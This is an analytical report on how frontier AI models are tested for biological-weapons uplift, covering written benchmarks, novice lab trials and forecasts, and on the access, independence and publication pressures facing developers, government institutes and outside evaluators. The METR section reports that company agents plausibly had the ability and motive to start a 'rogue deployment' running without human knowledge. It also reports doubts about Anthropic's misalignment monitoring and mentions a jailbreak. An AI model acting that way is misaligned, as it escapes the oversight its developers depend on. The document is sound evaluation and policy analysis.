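Anthropic's other results were mixed. On its two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would be reassuring and one above 80% would suggest that the model had crossed the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other, with five attempts at each. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than two older Claude models and well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Deloitte's specialists thought that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but that its mistakes would have caused many real attackers to fail.

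OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July, when it applied its "High" level of biological risk to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. A model belongs at this level if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems had said that some successors of its o3 model would probably reach this level (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could give a novice such help. It reasoned that its models had already been close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together be enough to reach it.

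The tests in the system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests) give no simple verdict:

| OpenAI's test | ChatGPT agent compared with people |
|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Above the human average of 40%, but no better than earlier models |
| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols, in its own words | Below the median expert score of 42% |
| Unpublished practical knowledge, multiple choice | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |

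SecureBio separately tested ChatGPT agent and found it about as good as o3, except on tasks that depended on searching through many sources. On ten very hard questions of that kind, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. A model with a 15% chance on each question would get four or more right about 5% of the time, so this is only moderate evidence of a real improvement. SecureBio had also deliberately picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the newer model.

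Seven outside experts in biosafety and biosecurity also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought its answers to ordinary questions were close to a specialist's level, but that some wrong details could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. They expected graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience to benefit most. OpenAI's definition is about novices, so this expectation fits it poorly, though the experts did worry about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

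OpenAI gave its next major model, GPT-5, the same precautionary rating, again without definitive evidence. It justified this approach in a June post, saying that waiting to see whether a biological attack happened before deciding on safeguards would be unacceptable.

Both companies judged that they could not rule out a danger, so a critic who replies that the tests don't prove a novice could make a weapon is not contradicting them. To contradict them, the critic would need evidence that the models give little help, such as a demanding test that a model fails even when skilled people try to get the best out of it.

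### The dispute over written tests

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified, because the tests made such help plausible.

Ho and Berg reviewed what eight companies had published about biological testing. Anthropic reported ten kinds of biological test for Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. They found none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. About 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were sets of questions that a computer could mark. Companies described most of the other tests so briefly that outsiders could not judge their quality. Some of that secrecy protects dangerous information, but Ho and Berg doubted that this explained all of it.

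In hacking tests, a success usually shows more than a failure. Ho and Berg argue that roughly the reverse is true of biology question sets. A model that can't answer the questions probably adds little risk, since answering them is easier than helping with a real project. A high score is ambiguous, because a real project might still fail for other reasons.

One such reason is that attackers would need hands-on skills, such as handling delicate materials or noticing that something looks wrong. Some experts doubt that a model can teach these skills, and neither a multiple-choice test nor a written plan measures them. Attackers would also need equipment and a place to work, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

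Ho and Berg answer that virologists who discuss these risks treat hands-on skill as one obstacle among several, and that some tacit knowledge can be put into words. The VCT was designed to test that kind of knowledge, so high scores on it should be some evidence. They add that many people already have access to laboratories, but those people usually have some training, so this reply hardly applies to the amateurs the companies were worried about.

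In September 2025, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* conceded that written trials are imperfect proxies for a real attempt, but argued that they show a model could plausibly help a non-expert more than the internet does. It also cited a small laboratory pilot as a reason to think tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many believed. Anthropic had been less confident in May, when it wrote in its system card that it did not know how uplift on a written test translated into real uplift.

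Outside researchers were also unconvinced by the evidence as a whole. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues examined research on whether models help people find information and plan attacks, and judged the field to be at an early stage. Some of them worked at Cohere and Mistral, which develop models, and so had an interest in the answer, as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

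### Novices and experts in 2026

In a study published in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, tested novices on a wider range of written tasks. The questions and tasks came from eight sets, and the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use only the internet, and others could also use several leading models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

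On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts outscored novices with models only on a test of general molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%.

| Study | Participants | Measure | Internet only | With a model |
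|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 12 teams of three | Viability of plan, 1 to 9 | 3.52 | 3.30 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists | Accuracy out of 10 | – | 0.88 higher |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 students | Accuracy out of 10 | – | 0.25 higher |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of eight to ten | Marks for plan | 25% | 63% (Opus 4) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Ten novices | VCT score | 5.1% | 27.7% |

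Anthropic described its trial as an update to RAND's and credited the change to better models. Better models probably explain most of it, because the ratio in Anthropic's trials rose from 1.53 with Sonnet 3.7 to 2.53 with Opus 4. But Anthropic had also removed the safeguards that had frustrated RAND's teams. Zhang and colleagues did not use special versions of the models, and 89.6% of the participants with access to the models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. That figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote, so it doesn't measure how often the models refused.

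The headline result, that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But the VCT answers, like those on the other question-and-answer tests, came from only ten people, whose backgrounds included English, film and psychology, so other novices might do noticeably better or worse.

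The comparison with experts was also uneven, because novices could spend up to 90 minutes on a VCT question while experts had 15 to 30. The experts worked without models, so the result can't show that a novice with a model matches an expert with one.

Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with models. Most of the novices tried to check the answers, and some probably rejected good ones. When novices with models said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time. Someone that sure of a wrong answer could waste months on a real project.

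The longest virology task showed no uplift. Novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone had received the most important scientific paper at the start. If so, much of the models' value to novices may be in finding the right source, and they help much less once a novice has it. This result is also less reliable than the others because the task instructions accidentally left out a required section.

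Trials with experts suggest that models help, but only partly. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that biologists with PhDs averaged 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, but the graders did not consider any of the plans fully viable.

Testers also disagree about how models compare with experts at solving laboratory problems. AISI reported in 2025 that models had surpassed people with PhDs, but in July of that year every model in OpenAI's test of faulty protocols scored below the median expert. The test's designers had inserted the errors into published protocols, and Ho and Berg doubt that these resemble the errors people make in practice. The expert baseline also depends on which experts take the test, and OpenAI's came from just 19 scientists.

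Developers were still using the VCT in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* ranks its model among the best on the questions without images, on which experts averaged 21.1%. It presents the result as a measure of virology knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

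## Biology in the laboratory: trials with novices

Written tests can't show how often a novice with a good plan would still fail in practice. A more direct test is to give novices harmless tasks in a real laboratory, let only half use models, and count how many succeed. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest such trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that models made no significant difference to how many people completed the main tasks. Yet the models available included o3, which had outscored nearly all the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test.

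### How the trial worked

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. If people had chosen for themselves, the most motivated might have picked the models, and their success would have seemed to come from the models.

Active Site blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, for the internet-only group. Four people admitted using AI anyway, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. Neither group could use email or messaging to ask an expert for help.

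The participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About half studied biological subjects. Those who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, compared with a general average of 100, so they were novices in the laboratory but not typical members of the public. Before random assignment, everyone took the same four-hour course on using language models.

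They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. These three represent the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The other two tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring an amount of RNA. Active Site kept the tasks biologically separate for safety. It provided a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions.

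Active Site registered its main outcome in advance as the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Choosing the main outcome after measuring many makes it easy to mistake luck for an effect. With 20 unrelated outcomes and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

The scoring was blind. Participants submitted samples under codes, and two coordinators shuffled the samples from both groups together before anyone measured them. After the study, Active Site lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original, because it had given participants too little starting material. It made the change before the analysts knew who had used models, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour one group. Participants knew which group they were in, however, and disappointment could have affected the effort of those who did not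 get the models.

### The results

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task, and the paper gives the ratios between the groups:

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
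| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a p-value of 0.059 on a one-sided test for improvement. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was larger and significant (80% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, so this is only moderate evidence. But people with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts, which makes a real benefit more likely.

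The models also seem to have helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group reached each of 21 steps. Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17. This pattern is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who gives up early misses every later step, so one early difference between the groups carries through the rest.

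After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They concluded that mid-2025 AI models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex procedures, but were associated with a modest benefit. That conclusion is fair, although the evidence for the benefit comes mostly from analyses other than the main one.

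Molecular cloning seems to have held the model group back. By the published rates, 14 people with models produced the virus, but only four of them also completed the cloning task, compared with five of the nine who produced the virus in the internet group. These numbers are tiny. In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may explain the difference. People with models requested materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right ones at about the same rate.

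### What nine successes can show

Only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, so a small amount of chance variation could change the result. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

Active Site had expected many more. It planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly

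$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The two *z* terms depend on how often the researchers will accept a false alarm or a missed effect. For a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, they add up to 2.93. The planned rates then require about 72 people per group, close to the 75 that Active Site calculated. Active Site would have needed about 350 people per group to detect a doubling of the 6.6% rate that the internet group actually achieved.

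Given its group sizes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect.

The trial can rule out some larger effects. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was 12% without models and 27% with them, a gain of 15 percentage points. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% without models and 40% with them.

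The forecast rise from 12% to 27% is a gain of 15 percentage points, well outside the trial's 95% interval, which runs from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better. As a ratio, though, the rise is 2.25, which the trial doesn't contradict because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. The ratio could matter more outside the trial. If people with more than eight weeks succeeded far more often in both groups, doubling their success rate would add many more successes than it could in the trial.

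### Whether participants could use the models

A null result might mean that the models could offer little help, or that novices could not get the help that was available. The model group averaged 23 prompts a day, about one every ten minutes, so most people did try. But 40% apparently never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. That figure may be too high because it leaves out images uploaded to Claude. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

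Token use did not clearly predict success. People who used more tokens had somewhat higher odds of success at cell culture, but the interval for the odds ratio was 0.71 to 2.73, which is consistent with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to spot a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. That fits the written tests by Zhang and colleagues, in which models alone often did better than the novices using them. A more experienced person might have gained more from the same models.

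Individual ability seems to have mattered a great deal. If success at cloning and at virus production had been unrelated, fewer than two people in the internet group would be expected to manage both, but five did. A trial of average novices can't show much about how far models help the most able novices, because it includes so few of them.

One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), warns that such trials may underestimate what models can do in the real world, where people have longer to learn to use them and outsiders build better tools. But the trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. The author says nobody yet knows whether the net effect is to overstate or understate the risk.

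### AISI's findings and the Los Alamos pilot

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, two months before the trial's results, was more worrying. It says that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI does not give the underlying rates. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the group using models did.

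This is consistent with Active Site's results, because writing a protocol is a different task from carrying it out. AISI's laboratory checks of some AI-written protocols show that the instructions can work, but not that a novice could follow them.

According to the same report, novices in AISI's internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (hands-on laboratory work) with a model. UK AISI gives no success rate or comparison group, so this claim isn't evidence of uplift. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

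AISI also reports that novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Active Site found no clear relationship, but its interval is wide enough to be consistent with one. Even a strong relationship would not prove that the model helped, because people whose experiments are going well have more reason to keep asking questions. AISI does not name the tasks or models in these laboratory studies, or say how much help people received. It said it aimed to publish more results, but does not seem to have done so.

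An earlier pilot shows how much the help given to participants can vary between trials. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten people with no laboratory experience from the staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five used only the internet. The task took about three days and used harmless bacteria. Participants received all the necessary materials, and an expert helped anyone who got stuck.

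| Study | Task | Models | Help from people | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | Three core tasks, eight weeks | o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and others | Safety training only | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 |
| Los Alamos, first attempt | One task, about three days | o1 | Expert help when stuck | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| AISI, written | Writing a protocol | Not named | Not stated | 4.7 times the odds | – |
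| AISI, laboratory | "Hard" tasks | Not named | Not stated | Some succeeded | No figures |

If o1 made no difference, a result at least as favourable to it as three successes to one would still occur about 26% of the time. The results after a second attempt are unclear because the paper reports one more success in the internet group, which would make two, but gives the total as three. An earlier version of the pilot used a ChatGPT model with vision and speech, which repeatedly told people to press red buttons that did not exist.

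Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should focus on detailed observation instead of statistical significance. They also recommended tasks that almost nobody in the internet group can complete, to leave room for a model to help. Active Site's core tasks were that hard, but nearly everyone with a model failed them too, which left very few successes to compare. Its records of individual steps showed more about how models helped. But a small observational study could not have ruled out the 15-point gain that forecasters expected.

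### Models since 2025

The trial ended on 22 August 2025. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. Later models might do better, especially if bad advice was part of the problem.

The best evidence on this is SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the trial's transcripts, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026). It reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. It also shows that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In its example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them, while a 2026 model gets both right.

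This makes the 2025 result weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, particularly for cloning, the only task on which the model group did worse. It doesn't show how many more novices would succeed today, because a novice who receives correct advice still has to carry it out. Even the 2025 models gave usable instructions for cell culture, and some users still failed.

SecureBio's Jia, Bostock and Mak also doubt that inexperience offers much protection. They argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The cell culture results partly support this, since many novices learned one such skill in eight weeks without AI. But the low success rate for the three core tasks suggests that learning several skills in that time is much harder.

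Developers are still testing newer models without novices. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. It reports that GPT-6 Astra performs better than GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that reads results correctly could be very useful to a novice, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether a novice would succeed with its help.

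Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Active Site's trial with 2026 models. The original cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, while developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A METR author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests are still a good guide. If a trial revealed a danger, developers could then tighten safeguards on models whose access they still controlled, but not on open-weight models.

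After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected only slow change. Parry and colleagues report median predictions that 7% of people with access to models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Those predictions came before the new analysis of the transcripts, so they may be too low.

A repeat of the same size would very probably detect a jump to 25% with models if the internet-only group stayed at 5%. But if the rates were 11% with models and 6.6% without, it would find a significant difference at most about a quarter of the time. It would also need its own internet-only group, because comparing new participants using 2026 models with the 2025 internet-only group would lose the benefit of random assignment. Any improvement could then be due to more capable recruits rather than better models.

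## What each tester can see, publish and gain

A tester may never get to run the strongest version of a model, or may need permission to publish. Almost every tester also gains more from some results than from others. A tester's interest in a result suggests which mistakes to look for, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

| Tester | What it can see | Who can limit publication | What it stands to gain |
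|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Unreleased models, training data, internal use | The developer itself | Publicity for a strong model, fewer restrictions on a safe one |
| AISI | Closed models with safeguards off | The British government, which it is part of | Influence on policy, continued cooperation from developers |
| CAISI, later CAISSI | Closed models with safeguards off, and help from other agencies | The US administration | Political support, evidence of an American lead |
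| Contracted evaluators | Anything from one document to internal models | Often the developer | Further access and contracts |
| Independent practitioners | Usually the public version | Usually nobody | Sales, reputation, publicity |

### Access to the model and access to the facts

Developers see the most. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models and describes in detail how the company monitors its staff's use of AI. But a developer can overlook faults in its own systems. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. The discovery made Anthropic's earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk look too favourable.

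Contracted evaluators' access varies widely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot study, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. It could therefore investigate a risk that a practitioner with a public subscription could not, that of a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one.

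Practitioners often know much more about the target, though. The maintainers of curl could recognise a harmless quirk of their program that Claude Mythos Preview had reported as a vulnerability, and Lebovic had unpublished flaws to use as private tasks. An institute with full access to a model may have neither advantage.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make outside evaluation useful now that major AI companies have promised evaluators access to their operations. The distinction in its title is a good one, because an evaluator who reads a company's own account can find weak arguments but can't easily find facts that the company left out. Access produces stronger evidence when evaluators choose what to examine, run their own tests, and publish enough for others to check their reasoning. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model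 is safe*, also reports doubts about evaluators' scientific methods and independence, which better access alone would not resolve.

### What METR saw and the public did not

METR's work on Anthropic's August report shows how much withheld evidence can matter. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. That risk depends partly on what the models can do.

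Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for METR in October Anthropic's conclusion that this risk was low. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

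The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. One case can't show that companies usually withhold unfavourable evidence, but it is a good reason not to assume that the missing parts of a report wouldn't change its conclusions.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments, but none of its conclusions. Even so, the power to veto makes the public record harder to interpret. If a developer blocks one critical review and allows three favourable ones, readers see only the three, and each reviewer can truthfully state that nobody censored their review.

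In November METR published two more assessments, for which it had much better access because Anthropic had shared a private version of its report and extensive other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

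Readers can't check that estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a plausible safety reason, but keeping research methods from competitors also benefits Anthropic commercially.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is much better than undisclosed redaction, because readers know where evidence is missing. But METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Nobody outside the two organisations can judge whether it chose the right ones, so the public has to treat the estimate largely as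 expert testimony.

The October review had far less access than the November assessments, but it was published without redactions. Evaluators may often face this trade-off between access and openness, since a company that shows them more has more to hide from competitors. But it isn't inevitable. In the four-company pilot, METR reported that the redacted material was not important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

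### The American institute in 2026

CAISI's own government could decide what it published. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that his removal was thought to be partly because of the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, his former employer. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a part of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, told Axios that month that independent measurement was essential to understanding frontier AI (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

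President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. The Wall Street Journal reported the following week, citing unnamed sources, that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

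The pause was either partial or temporary, because CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. Both are Chinese open-weight models, which CAISI can test without an agreement with the developer. The GLM-5.2 assessment also gave scores for named American models, so the government had not suppressed every American result.

The July reports may still have been narrower than earlier ones. In August Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, objected that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). By then Fall had resigned as director after three months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

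Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published number is correct. An administration that wants to show an American lead has a reason to release results in which Chinese models trail. There is no evidence that CAISI hid a result in which a Chinese model did well, and AISI and Irregular reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2 with their own tests. But without a rule on what CAISI must publish, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing, did not test, or was not allowed to report.

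Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI publish again. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), his office praises the institute for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. It also describes the classified process that the executive order set up instead to measure the hacking ability of advanced models. The Treasury Secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA run this process, and the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

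Involving the NSA makes sense because it knows things about real attacks and defences that a civilian institute may not, and because publishing a precise account of what a model can break could help an attacker. But secrecy also excludes people who would find mistakes. The NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement for lacking any outside validation.

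Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government has also not disclosed its framework for deciding which frontier models developers can release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records and sued to get them. In September it received 132 almost entirely redacted pages, which revealed little more than the names of two White House technology officials involved. It is unclear how far this framework overlaps with the classified hacking tests.

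A government can restrict access to a model based on an assessment that outsiders can't see. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing an undisclosed security concern. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), the concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way around the safeguards. The department lifted the last restrictions after 18 days. Five senators asked the department how it distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and whether independent experts can take part in the testing.

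*Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Morales, 2026) reports that Trump told federal agencies at the end of September to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The institute's name changed after that, and by 12 October it was CAISSI.

Who controls CAISSI matters more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center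 for AI safety* (2026), also says the institute has stopped publishing its research. That may be true of the autumn, but it can't be true of the whole period since June, given the two July assessments.

The government describes these changes as coordination. After the June report, a White House spokeswoman told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort". A senior Commerce official told The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the institute about six months earlier. A White House official spoke of coordination problems. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions, but pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

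Some people think being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. It could use both, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's. Critics fear officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened to a published result. The risk is greater for results that stay inside the government, because outside testers can't compare them with their own.

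### What practitioners gain and risk

Practitioners can usually publish without anyone's permission, but some, such as AISLE, Semgrep and XBOW, publish findings that make their own products look useful. Others gain reputation, because a surprising result about a famous model attracts more attention than confirming an institute's finding.

This can distort the public record even if everyone is honest. Suppose 20 security companies each run a small test of their own product against a frontier model, and the products and the model are all equally good. About ten products will score higher than the model by luck. If only those ten companies publish, readers see ten favourable reports and no unfavourable ones. Registering a test in advance, as Active Site did for its laboratory trial, helps prevent this, but security companies rarely seem to do it.

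Publishing also has drawbacks. Readers may expose an embarrassing weakness, as one did with Fort's FreeBSD test. A practitioner who publishes private tasks to prove a result can't rely on them for testing later models. Releasing a working attack could help criminals. Testers who depend on a developer's invitation, as XBOW did, might reasonably worry that a harsh report would keep them from being invited again.

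Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate what their models can do. An alarming capability is good publicity, as Stenberg suspected when he described the excitement over Mythos Preview as marketing. But a developer that concludes its model has crossed a dangerous threshold may have to add safeguards or delay a release. How a developer's interests might have affected a claim therefore depends on the kind of claim it is making.

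### Whether anyone acts on the findings

Outside evaluators can report a danger, but they usually can't make a company respond. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public responses to outside evaluations. It identified 1,120 findings in 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Of these findings, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible safety hazard.

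The Belfer Center classed 179 findings as significant risks and found no specific, proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them, or 86%. A response counted only if the company documented a measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

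The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on, because a company might repair a problem quietly or credit its own staff. If companies had silently dealt with half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Nobody outside the companies can tell how often this happens, which is a serious problem in itself. An evaluator who gets no answer doesn't learn whether the company fixed the fault, disputed the finding or never read it.

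The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, wants to change who chooses and pays AI auditors. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would set standards for auditors and accredit those that meet them. Developers that opted in would pay fees into a common system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each job. Auditors would then have less reason to please a developer in the hope of being hired again.

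The clearinghouse could face the same political pressure as CAISI. The proposal acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions will significantly erode the independence of federal agencies, so it would have private auditors do the testing under government oversight. That would make it harder for an official to rewrite a particular result. But an administration that controlled accreditation and assignments could put pressure on every accredited auditor at once, while today it can halt only its own institute's reports.

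The proposal is still better than letting developers pick their evaluators, provided Congress also protects the auditors' right to publish. Neutral assignment deals with commercial influence but does little about political influence. Since the scheme is voluntary, a developer expecting a bad result could also stay out.

In October the Federation published a different proposal for the classified hacking tests. Research centres that the federal government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess models before the agencies decided. They have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would test. They would be well placed to catch a technical mistake by the NSA, but would be a weaker check on political interference because they depend on the Department of Defense for their contracts.

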